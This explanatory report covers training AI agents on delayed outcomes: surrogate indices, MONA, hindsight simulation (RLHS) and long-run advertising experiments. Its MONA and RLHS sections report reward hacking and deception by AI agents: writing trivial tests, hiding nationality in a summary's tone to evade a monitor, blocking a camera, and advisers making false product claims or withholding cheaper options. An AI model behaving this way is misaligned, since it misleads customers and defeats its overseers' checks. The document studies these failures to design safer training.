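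Partial outcomes have an advantage over a fixed index because the algorithm doesn't have to assume that early measures capture an action's whole effect. If a show starts well and then loses its listeners, the algorithm corrects its prediction as data from later days arrive.

### From evaluation to reward

An index that works well for evaluating experiments can fail as an agent's reward, because the agent looks for whatever scores highest. Suppose the mattress company's agent offers a prize draw to anyone who compares models on the website. In the first week 40% of people compare models, but the draw doesn't make anyone want a mattress and leads to no extra sales. The index still gives each of these visitors a 21% chance of buying and predicts that 10% of the whole group will buy, more than the introduction's 8%.

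In the past data, people compared models because they were interested in a mattress, but the prize draw gives people another reason to compare them. Athey and colleagues describe the same problem with clickbait, which gets clicks without creating interest in the product. They recommend also measuring time spent on the website. That helps with ordinary clickbait, but an agent rewarded for both clicks and time could add a long quiz to the prize draw. Yang and colleagues give a subtler example. If only devoted subscribers used to read a certain section of the newspaper, reading it predicts loyalty. An offer that gets other subscribers to read it raises the predicted revenue without making them as loyal as the section's usual readers.

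Even without such tricks, searching among many actions favors the ones that the index overrates. Suppose 100 advertisements are equally effective, and the index typically overrates or underrates each by one percentage point. If a company evaluates only one of them, the estimate is right on average, but if an agent picks the highest-scoring of the 100, the index overrates its pick by about 2.5 points. Showing each advertisement to more people won't reduce these errors, because they come from the relation between early measures and late sales, not from small samples. Yang and colleagues' policy is still the best one if the index gets the sign of every difference in effect right, but this is harder when actions are about equally effective.

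Agents also tend to continue what they are doing, but Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that the index counts only the treatment people received before the company took the early measures. Suppose each week of a campaign adds one sale that week, half a sale the next week, and so on. Over 26 weeks, the campaign adds about 50 sales. An index based on the first two weeks predicts four, because past customers with similar early measures weren't still seeing the campaign.

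Tran and colleagues instead use the short experiment to learn how customers change from one period to the next while the treatment continues, then calculate the treatment's long-run value as in reinforcement learning. This requires no past data on late outcomes. But the company's description of each customer has to include everything that matters for what happens next, and the pattern of change has to stay the same after the experiment ends.

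The Boston Globe's second experiment shows how an index-based policy can keep learning. It included about 95,000 subscribers and six treatments, five of them new, such as a $20 gift card and a plain thank-you email. The policy from the first experiment could predict who should get an offer but not which new offer would work best, so Yang and colleagues assigned the six treatments at random among the chosen subscribers. They also partly randomized who got an offer. When they compared the two experiments, they found some evidence that the relation between actions and outcomes had changed, and they used only the newer data to train the next policy.

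An agent that learns from an index needs the same kind of random variation, and the company has to follow some of those customers until the late outcome arrives. Even then, the agent could run prize draws for six months before the company saw the missing sales and corrected its reward. The company could prevent this by allowing only actions similar to those in its past data, but then the agent could not discover a new kind of campaign that works better.

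## Rewarding judged future value, by foresight or by hindsight

A surrogate index is least reliable for a new kind of action, because nothing in the past data resembles it. But a person or another AI model can often judge whether a new action is likely to turn out well, and a developer can reward the agent based on that judgement without waiting for the outcome. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an overseer judge each action before anyone has seen its outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent can manipulate such judgements, so its evaluator sees a simulation of the consequences before judging.

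### Approval in place of later rewards

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent's score for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here *r^I* is the immediate reward and *r^A* is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest score at each step. Rewards from later steps don't count, as if the discount factor were 0. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings, or another AI system.

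Suppose the mattress company's agent earns an immediate reward for first-week sales, which are 4.5 per hundred people for the reminder and 3.2 for the introduction. A marketing manager expects another 0.5 later sales per hundred from the reminder and 4.5 from the introduction. Adding these estimates gives scores of 5.0 and 7.7, so the agent picks the introduction. The true figure for the introduction's later sales is 4.8, slightly above the manager's guess, but any guess above 1.8 would have led to the same choice.

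Approval serves the same purpose as the value that Pardo and colleagues added at the end of a short episode. Their hopping robot had to learn that value from experience, whereas an overseer can approve an action for benefits that no episode has recorded. Farquhar and colleagues require that approval not depend on observing what the action led to. A surrogate index would break this rule because it scores an advertisement by what customers did after seeing it.

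### Why a multi-step hack doesn't pay

Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose the mattress company's agent first designs a sales report and then runs a campaign that the report will measure. An honest report scores 3, and the best campaign under it scores 5. A report that leaves out returned mattresses looks slightly worse to the overseer and scores 2, but it lets the agent earn 9 from hard-selling advertisements.

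An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, 8 and 11, and learns to leave the returns out of the report. With MONA, the agent compares only 3 and 2 when it designs the report, so it learns to write the honest one. This works as long as the overseer sees no reason to prefer the other report, even if the overseer doesn't notice that it hides something.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with causal diagrams. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can affect every later reward through the situations it leads to, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the score for an action includes only that step's reward and approval, so the agent has no incentive to control anything later. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself.

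This argument also applies to methods that pass credit back to early actions. RUDDER, for example, if it worked perfectly, would credit the misleading report with the high score that follows. The better a method is at finding early steps that lead to a reward, the faster an agent can learn hacks whose first step earns no immediate reward.

### Experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments where multi-step hacks were possible. Both methods used the same supervision and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

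In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower on the training reward but higher on separate, high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had to tell the model to program badly to leave it room for improvement.

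In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent never mentioned nationality, but it scored higher than the finances alone allowed. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationalities, its score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as the finances allowed, and changing the nationalities made no difference.

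The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera, but MONA agents didn't. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the hack. This suggests that MONA changes which behavior training reinforces, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering hacks.

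The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. The results are therefore good evidence about incentives, but they don't show that a real overseer could supply good approval for a difficult task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval from simple models that had learned to predict whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behavior:

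| | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they aren't an independent replication. The agent in the last row trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. As Heath points out, an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in that row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

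### Plans the overseer can't appreciate

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move low approval.

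Go has an exact definition of winning, so a strange move that leads to a win is a good move. When a task's reward is imperfect, a strange strategy that scores well might be brilliant or might just exploit a flaw in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues don't expect people to tell the two apart reliably, so they accept losing some brilliant strategies.

The size of the loss depends on the overseer. If approval equals the return that an expert would get from the next situation onwards, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert:

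$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[v_{\text{expert}}(s')\right] \right)$$

where *s*′ is the next situation. The agent improves on the expert's choice at each step, and if the expert were perfect, the agent would be too. But a manager who has never seen an introductory campaign pay off might expect only one later sale per hundred people. The introduction would then score 4.2 against the reminder's 5.0, and the agent would stop buying it, as it did with the seven-day window.

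A compromise is to count real rewards for the next few steps, called the horizon, and use approval for everything after that. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon helped the agent when approval was very noisy, but it also made hacking more likely. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, so that the hack took more steps, longer horizons remained safe. A developer who doesn't know what hacks exist can't tell how many steps they would take, so they have to keep the horizon short as a precaution.

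An agent trained with a short horizon may still reason about the distant future, because predicting which actions an overseer will approve may require working out their long-run consequences. It could also acquire goals that its training never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this objection, citing the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and claim only that MONA removes the incentive created by training on later rewards. A company could accidentally restore that incentive if it trained twenty agents with MONA and kept the one with the highest reported sales after six months, since this would favor any agent that happened to leave product returns out of its reports.

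In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still find and fix most reward hacks. They intended it for later systems whose hacks people might not be able to detect.

### How an agent can mislead its judge

Liang and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI system's responses and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. People usually compare responses straight after a conversation, before they have acted on the advice, so they have to guess how useful it will be. The system can raise its score by making them too optimistic about the advice.

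To describe this, Liang and colleagues define two values:

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[\,EU(s,z)\,\right], \qquad \overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[\,EU(s,z)\,\right]$$

*EU* is the person's expected utility over a set period, given the real state of the world *s* and the person's state of mind *z* after the conversation. The first formula, the foresight value, averages over *b*, what the person believes about the world. The second, the hindsight value, averages over *P^W*, the predictions of a world model (an AI model that simulates what happens next). The person's state of mind affects both values because it determines what they do, such as which product they buy. But in the foresight value, it also determines how good they expect the result to be.

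Suppose an adviser falsely tells a customer that a cheap television has 8K resolution. The foresight value is high because the customer believes the claim. The hindsight value is low if the world model has access to the television's real resolution but not to the conversation. The adviser can still influence what the customer buys, but a false claim no longer makes the purchase look good. In Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the evaluator judges the conversation after seeing the simulated result.

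### The shopping adviser

Liang and colleagues tested this with advisers for shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer chose between three products, each with a price and eight other features that only the adviser could see. The advisers were two small language models from Meta, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and compared the conversations. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

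They measured true utility by what the customer bought. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. In one example, the customer needed 8K resolution, and the two televisions known to have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying them would score 1 and 0.77 respectively. An adviser trained on immediate feedback instead recommended a $1,010 television, claiming it had 8K resolution although its description didn't give the resolution.

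As training on immediate feedback continued, customers' satisfaction rose and their true utility fell. These are the final results for Llama 2 7B, trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Both measures run from −1 to 1:

| What the evaluator saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| An outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
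| An outcome simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something unsuitable, even though their satisfaction was close to the maximum. Showing the outcome first made utility positive. The larger model was only slightly better as a simulator than the adviser's own model. With DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model, true utility was −0.51 with immediate feedback and again 0.18 with simulated outcomes.

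Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use advisers based on Llama 3 8B in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the adviser from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers also said whether they would keep or return it:

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
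| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a shop that surveyed customers right after the conversation would have had no reason to prefer the more honest adviser. The differences in the other three rows are too large to be due to chance. But the purchases were imaginary and participants learned the outcome within minutes, so the study provides good evidence about misleading advice but little evidence about effects that take months.

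The evaluator usually saw only whether the chosen product was suitable, which let the adviser withhold information. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The adviser trained on simulated outcomes named a suitable one at $950 but didn't mention another at $770. The customer bought the $950 model, and because it met the requirement, the omission went unnoticed. In a version where the evaluator had full information about the outcome, satisfaction and true utility matched more closely.

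### Whose judgement to trust

Both groups accept that an agent can mislead an overseer, but Farquhar and colleagues consider it dangerous to train an agent on distant outcomes, while Liang and colleagues worry about asking for feedback before the outcome is known. Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, which they regard as a single-step hack that MONA can't prevent. They would handle sycophancy with better tools for checking an AI system's work, because they expect overseers to find single steps easier to judge than long plans.

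The disagreement is therefore about whether an overseer's forecast or a measure of the outcome is easier to fool. Farquhar and colleagues tested an outcome measure in the loan environment by basing approval on a simulated outcome. A frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and decided on the loan, and the agent earned approval if the decision scored well. The agent learned to influence these decisions by hinting at nationality through the tone of its summary, so hacking returned even though the agent was still optimizing only one step at a time.

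This set-up resembles RLHS, where an adviser speaks, a simulated customer acts and the result determines the score. But the RLHS shopping experiment measured whether the product met the customer's needs, while the loan environment's score rewarded the use of nationality, which the researchers didn't want. Correcting false beliefs about an outcome, as hindsight does, can't fix a score that rewards the wrong outcome.

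Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval by how safe they expect them to be. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this is very restrictive. They usually prefer to have the overseer predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on with the task. Asking a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, is riskier. Traders might notice the hint about nationality and correctly predict a high score, leading the overseer to approve a hack without understanding it. They rank approval based on simulated outcomes as less safe still, and using real outcomes would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

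### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a world model's errors don't depend on what the adviser says, so the adviser has no incentive to distort its predictions. But the adviser can still exploit existing errors. Suppose the world model predicts that 90% of people who buy a soft mattress will keep it, when only 60% do, and correctly predicts 80% for a firm one. An adviser trained on these predictions would learn to steer customers towards the soft mattress, perhaps without saying anything false. Of every hundred buyers, 60 would keep their mattress instead of 80.

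The shopping experiment hardly tested whether RLHS would work with unreliable long-term forecasts, because a simulator could work out from the list of features whether a television was suitable. Predicting whether someone will still like a mattress in six months is much harder. The good result with the smaller simulator shows only that RLHS can tolerate some mistakes in an easy prediction task.

A simulation also has to stop somewhere. If it covers *N* steps, Liang and colleagues show that the error in comparing two policies is at most

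$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where *r* is the reward in one step. With γ at 0.99 per day and daily rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 73 after 30 days and 16 after 180, out of a possible total of 100. Extending a simulation costs far less than waiting for real outcomes, but the formula assumes that the simulated rewards are correct, and predictions usually get less reliable as they reach further ahead.

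### Combining and separating the two

A company could use hindsight to train its overseers instead of its agent. Managers would study old campaigns and their six-month sales, learn which kinds tended to pay off late, and approve or reject the agent's new campaigns without seeing their results. This would help the manager who undervalued the introduction, and it would follow MONA's rule. But if the company kept retraining its managers on the agent's own results, they might learn to approve whatever raised reported sales, including reports that leave out returns. The agent would then learn from distant outcomes again, but more slowly.

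Another combination would show the overseer simulated outcomes only for facts the agent can't change, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The overseer would judge everything else by foresight. This would expose the false claims in Liang and colleagues' experiment without rewarding the agent for influencing how the company measures success.

An experiment could separate the two methods by changing the shopping task in two ways. In some versions, the customer could check the adviser's claims before rating them. In others, the adviser would first write down the customer's requirements, and the simulator would judge the purchase against that list. An adviser could then make every purchase look successful by leaving out the difficult requirements, much as the programming agent wrote trivial tests. The researchers would measure true utility against the original requirements, which neither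 the overseer nor the simulator would see. The arguments in the two papers imply these results:

| | Customer can check claims | Customer can't check claims |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements are fixed | Both methods work | Simulated outcomes work better |
| Adviser writes the requirements | MONA works better | Both methods can fail |

Neither paper reports such an experiment. If the mattress company's agent both writes the advertisements and designs the sales report, the company's situation is closest to the experiment's hardest case, where both methods can fail.

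## How much value arrives after the window closes

Surrogate indices, adstock and judged forecasts are worth using only if a good part of an action's effect arrives after a short window closes. In the mattress company's introduction campaign, 90% of the sales come after the first week, but that figure is invented. Binet and Field think brand advertising works slowly, while many people who run experiments for online platforms consider early results a fair guide to later ones. In the long experiments that bear on this dispute, the results differ by kind of action.

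### Four weeks after a display campaign

The broadest evidence on online advertising comes from 432 experiments that Johnson and colleagues analyzed. In the summer of 2015, 431 advertisers ran them on Google's display network, which places advertisements on about two million websites. The average experiment lasted 20 days and included about 4 million people, 30% of them in the holdout. Google used ghost ads, as in the sporting-goods experiment. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's website by 17% and conversions by 8%.

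To measure carryover, Johnson and colleagues kept comparing the two groups for 28 days after each campaign ended. In 89 experiments they had enough later data and a clear enough effect during the campaign. They expressed the later effect as a fraction of the earlier one:

$$\text{carryover} = \frac{\Delta(28) - \Delta(0)}{\Delta(0)}$$

Here Δ(0) is the number of extra visits the campaign had caused by its last day, and Δ(28) is the total four weeks later. If a campaign caused 1,000 extra visits while it ran and 164 more in the next four weeks, its carryover was 16.4%. That was the average, leaving out a few extreme results, but the typical campaign had much less:

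| | Visits | Visitors (each person counted once) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +16.4% | +6.2% |
| Median | +2.9% | 0.0% |
| 10th percentile | −46.9% | −24.4% |
| 90th percentile | +97.1% | +52.6% |

In the median campaign, a company that stopped counting on the last day would have recorded 97% of the extra visits it would have counted by four weeks later. At the 90th percentile, it would have recorded only half. The mattress company's introduction campaign sells 20 mattresses in its first week and about 28 over the next four weeks, a carryover of 140%. Fewer than one in ten of the real campaigns had a carryover that large, at least in visits.

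Negative carryover means that the holdout partly caught up, because the advertisements had brought forward some visits that people would have made later. In 32% of the campaigns the effect shrank steadily after the advertising ended, by a median of 1.2% a day. It grew in 58% and showed no clear trend in the remaining 10%. *Dynamics of Retail Advertising* (Anderson, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment with a retailer's catalogs that found effects in both directions. The paper argues that a catalog can win customers from competitors, which adds sales, and can also lead people to buy sooner, which takes sales from later months. For the firm's best customers, the long-run effect may be negative.

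Most of these campaigns did not fit adstock, which assumes that carryover is positive and fades by a constant fraction each day. The campaigns with shrinking effects contradict the first assumption. Johnson and colleagues tested the second on the campaigns with growing effects, where a geometric curve fitted better than a straight line only about half the time. Adstock therefore described roughly three campaigns in ten. In those, the median δ was 0.77 or 0.84 per day, depending on the statistical criterion, so 90% of the carryover arrived within 9 to 13 days.

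The experiments may still understate slow effects. People who deleted their cookies disappeared from the later data. Only campaigns with a clear effect while they ran were included, which excluded advertising that does little at first and works later, the kind Binet and Field care about. Google didn't share details of the campaigns, so Johnson and colleagues couldn't separate brand advertising from performance advertising. Four weeks is also too short to see a purchase in the third month.

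Visits are also an imperfect measure of sales. In experiments that recorded both, a 10% rise in visits typically came with only a 5.1% rise in conversions, because the people the advertisements brought in were less likely to buy than the usual visitors. The carryover figures therefore probably overstate the value of a late visit.

### Three years of television advertising

Television experiments have followed customers for much longer. *A Summary of Fifty-Five In-Market Experimental Estimates of the Long-Term Effect* (Lodish et al., 1995) covers 55 tests of advertising for established packaged goods. For a year, one group of households in each test saw more advertising for a product than a matched group did. After the extra advertising stopped, researchers tracked both groups' purchases for another two years.

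When the extra advertising had a significant effect in the first year, it produced about as many extra sales over the next two years as it had in the first, mainly because households in the test group bought the product at a higher rate. When it had no significant effect in the first year, on average it had none later either.

Even a one-year window would therefore have missed half the effect of the successful campaigns. But the tests don't support the idea that brand advertising can pay off after a long period with no visible result. They also don't show how early the successes became visible, so a campaign with a clear effect after twelve months might have shown none after one week.

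Carryover of 100% over two years isn't directly comparable with 16% over four weeks, since the television tests left far more time for late sales. Johnson and colleagues add that people may pay less attention to online display advertisements, which may also be less suited to building a brand. The medium alone doesn't explain the difference, because they also cite an experiment with restaurant advertisements on a search platform, where about 90% of the effect persisted from one week to the next.

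Many television campaigns had no measurable effect to carry over. In a larger collection of 292 tests by Lodish and colleagues, only 39% showed a significant gain in sales, even under a lenient standard that one in five campaigns with no effect would pass by chance.

### Brands that stop advertising

If past advertising keeps bringing in sales, a brand that stops advertising should decline slowly. Gelzinis, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *What happens when brands stop advertising?*, looked for this decline in more than 20 years of records for an Australian category of consumer goods. They found 57 cases in which a brand cut all its mass-media advertising for at least a year. Compared with the last advertised year, average sales were 16% lower after one year, 25% lower after two and 36% lower after three.

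The averages combine brands that fared very differently. All 20 brands that had been shrinking beforehand kept shrinking, and their sales halved in two years on average. Brands with stable sales held roughly steady for two years, then declined. Large and medium-sized brands that had been growing kept growing for a year or two, while small growing brands began to decline.

The decline may overstate the effect of advertising, because a company that expects a product to fail may cut its advertising first, and sales would have fallen anyway. Phua, Hartnett and colleagues (2023), in *When brands go dark*, found a similar steady loss of market share among 365 American brands in 22 categories. That makes the pattern more general, but it doesn't separate the effect of stopping from the reasons for stopping.

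Controlled tests suggest that sales often fall slowly after a brand stops advertising. Gelzinis and colleagues review more than 150 American tests in which one group of households stopped seeing a brand's television advertising and a matched group kept seeing it. Just over half showed no significant difference in sales within a year. In tests for Budweiser beer, sales held up for a year without advertising, and small declines appeared only after 18 months.

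Cutting advertising is therefore an action with an immediate benefit and a cost that may arrive long after the window closes. Suppose a brand has $10 million in annual sales, earns 40 cents of profit on each dollar before advertising, and spends $1 million a year on advertising. If it stops, and its sales follow the Australian averages entirely because it stopped, the yearly results are:

| Year without advertising | Advertising saved | Profit lost on sales | Net result |
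|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 million | $0.64 million | +$0.36 million |
| 2 | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | 0 |
| 3 | $1.00 million | $1.44 million | −$0.44 million |

The company would be slightly worse off over the three years. An agent scored on the first year's profit would learn to cut the budget. If an established brand kept its sales steady for the first year, as many did in the controlled tests, the cut would look even better.

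Resuming advertising doesn't quickly undo the damage. In 14 of the Australian cases, the brand resumed advertising after a one-year pause. Ten of those brands had been growing or stable before the pause, and only five of the ten were back on their earlier course a year after resuming.

### How listeners and searchers respond to more advertisements

Advertising also affects whether people keep using the service that carries it. An agent that manages a platform's ads could earn more this week by showing more of them, but the users it annoys might leave over the following months.

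In an unusually long experiment on this, the internet radio service Pandora followed almost 35 million listeners for 21 months from June 2014 (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). Nine groups each had a different combination of three, four or six breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two advertisements per break. A control group kept the usual schedule. Because Pandora couldn't always sell every slot, the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements an hour.

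The effect of advertising on listening time grew for about a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months. In the first month, 1% more advertising reduced listening time by about 0.02%. By the end the reduction was 0.07%, so a one-month experiment would have understated the long-run response by a factor of about three. Most of the loss came from listeners opening the app on fewer days or giving it up, and only about a fifth came from shorter listening on the days they used it.

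However, the late losses were not large enough to make extra advertisements reduce the total that people heard. The control group heard about 3.6 an hour, so one more was an increase of 28%. At the first month's sensitivity, the total number of advertisements heard would rise by about 27%. At the final sensitivity, it would rise by about 25%. A short experiment would have badly misjudged the loss of listeners but come close on the number of advertisements delivered. (Profit also depends on what advertisers pay for the extra slots and on subscriptions, which increased in the groups with more advertisements.)

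Google did find a case where the long-run answer differed from the short-run one. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by the Google search advertising researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, describes studies of "ads blindness", in which people learn to ignore ads. A simple comparison over several months can't measure this well, because seasons and system changes alter the ads' immediate effect and hide the slower change in users.

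Their solution compares two groups who see the same advertisements today but have different histories. One group has had the new system for months. The other is drawn at random each day from a large pool of users who normally have the old system. Suppose the new system shows 10% more advertisements, and the newly drawn users click on 5% of them while the long-exposed users click on 4.5%. The difference must come from what the long-exposed users have learned. With 10% more advertisements but 10% fewer clicks on each, the new system ends up with about 1% fewer clicks in total than the old one.

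These studies usually lasted about three months. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that ad blindness depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, including the pages those ads led to. Good ads made people more willing to click later ones. Google changed its auction to give more weight to quality, and over two years it cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half. They report that this was good for both users and the business, whereas short tests might have supported showing more ads.

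An average over active users can hide this kind of harm even in a long test, because people who leave drop out of the average. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, a paper from Huawei, propose measuring the change in a user's total remaining value instead:

$$\Delta \text{value} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big[\, f_T(t)\,S_T(t) - f_C(t)\,S_C(t) \,\big]$$

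Simionato and colleagues used real click records from 41,768 people to simulate adding advertisements between videos or songs. On their click measure, the change gained 0.32 in the first week and almost nothing per active user in the long run, but it lowered total remaining value by 0.70 because people left. The researchers chose the rate at which people left, so the simulation shows how a platform could overlook the loss but not how often that happens.

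### Reasons to trust the early result

People who run experiments for online platforms generally expect early and late effects to have the same sign. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Their usual problem was to predict from a week of data how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect daily use six months later. They largely agreed that effects rarely reverse sign, and that reversals look more common in published work because they are interesting.

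In 200 Netflix experiments, conclusions after two weeks and two months usually agreed. A 2012 Microsoft study found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. At Pinterest, adding notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run, so the effect shrank by nearly two thirds but remained positive.

Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same metric. For example, a platform would predict daily use over six months from daily use in the first week. One reason this surrogate is hard to improve on is that the long-run metric is often an average that includes the first week. Participants also judged a surrogate mainly by whether it led to the same decision as the long-run result, and matching the decision is easier than predicting the size of the effect.

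The short-term effect of a change can differ greatly in size from its long-term effect, even when both have the same sign. Participants reported that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes about a month to reach half of its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a platform would see about 15% of the final effect after one week.

Sigerson and colleagues list three areas where reversals are more likely: the quality of content, heavy monetization in games and pricing. The clearest cases concern quality:

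| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed ranking penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users | Posts shown up by about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and rose above the holdout's after three months |
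| Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them | Time spent fell at first | Time spent was higher after a year |

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, provides a possible explanation. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results worse, people at first searched more to complete the same task. The extra searches looked like success in the short run, although they were a sign of frustration. People then gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

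In games, aggressive selling can raise revenue now and drive players away later. Airbnb found reversals in pricing that were connected with how far ahead people book. A lower price might, for example, fill rooms early that would otherwise have been booked later at a higher price.

The early version of a metric also does badly when the outcome is a rare, one-time event. Sigerson and colleagues give travel bookings as an example, and mattress purchases clearly belong in the same group. New products and radical changes do too, since a company has little comparable experience with them.

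Two kinds of selection weaken the claim that reversals are rare. Platforms tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so the experiments that continue are not typical. They stop obviously harmful ones especially quickly, so they seldom learn whether an early loss would have turned into a gain, as it did for YouTube. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence on how effects change over time is scarce.

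### The right sign and the wrong ranking

Even if the workshop's main finding is correct, it may be of little help to an advertising agent. A platform usually asks whether one change is better than leaving the product alone, which depends on the sign of the effect. An agent with a limited budget has to choose between advertisements that may all help, so it needs to rank them.

In the first version of the reminder and introduction example, both advertisements raise sales in the first week and in the long run. In a study of sign reversals, both would count as successes for the seven-day window, even though the window ranks them in the wrong order.

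The Google experiments suggest that real campaigns differ enough for this to happen. Suppose one campaign causes 1,000 extra visits while it runs and has the 10th-percentile carryover, and another causes 500 and has the 90th-percentile carryover. Four weeks later, the first has caused a total of 531 extra visits and the second 986. The campaign that first looked weaker has caused nearly twice as many extra visits, although both totals are still positive.

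That pair is extreme, and chance error makes the measured differences between campaigns larger than the true ones. If both campaigns had the median carryover, their ranking wouldn't change. Mistakes are most likely when an agent compares actions that work in different ways, such as a discount for people ready to buy and a first introduction to the product. A short window is safer for choosing between two versions of the same discount, because their delays are probably similar.

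The evidence points to these conclusions for particular kinds of action:

| Kind of action | What a short window is likely to get wrong |
|---|---|
| Small changes to a product or to one advertisement, with a frequent outcome such as daily viewing | Usually little that would alter the decision |
| Online display campaigns | Usually little, but sometimes the size by half or more, and therefore the ranking |
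| Successful television campaigns for established products | The size, since even a full year misses about half |
| Changes that affect how often people return | The size, often by a factor of three or more |
| Stopping all advertising for an established brand | Possibly the sign, since savings come first and lost sales may take more than a year |
| Showing many more advertisements, promoting clickbait or selling hard to existing users | Possibly the sign, because users lose trust or leave slowly |
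| Introducing people to something they rarely buy | Probably the size and the ranking, though direct evidence is thin |

In most cases where the sign is in doubt, the action uses up something the company built earlier, such as a habit, trust or familiarity with a brand. The early score counts the company's gain from using it up but not the later loss. Conversely, when YouTube demoted poor videos or Google showed fewer advertisements, the company gave up some activity or revenue at first and gained from users' trust later.

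The workshop teams' evidence comes mostly from changes that people designed and thought worth testing. An agent that searches for whatever scores best in the first week may find more of the actions in the lower half of the table than a random sample of past experiments would contain.

### Experiments that would settle the dispute

A platform could estimate how common reversals are by choosing some ordinary experiments at random and extending them for six months or a year. Random choice would remove the bias that arises when teams extend only their most important changes. The platform would have to include experiments that looked bad at first, perhaps with a small share of users to limit any harm, because otherwise it would miss the ones that improve later.

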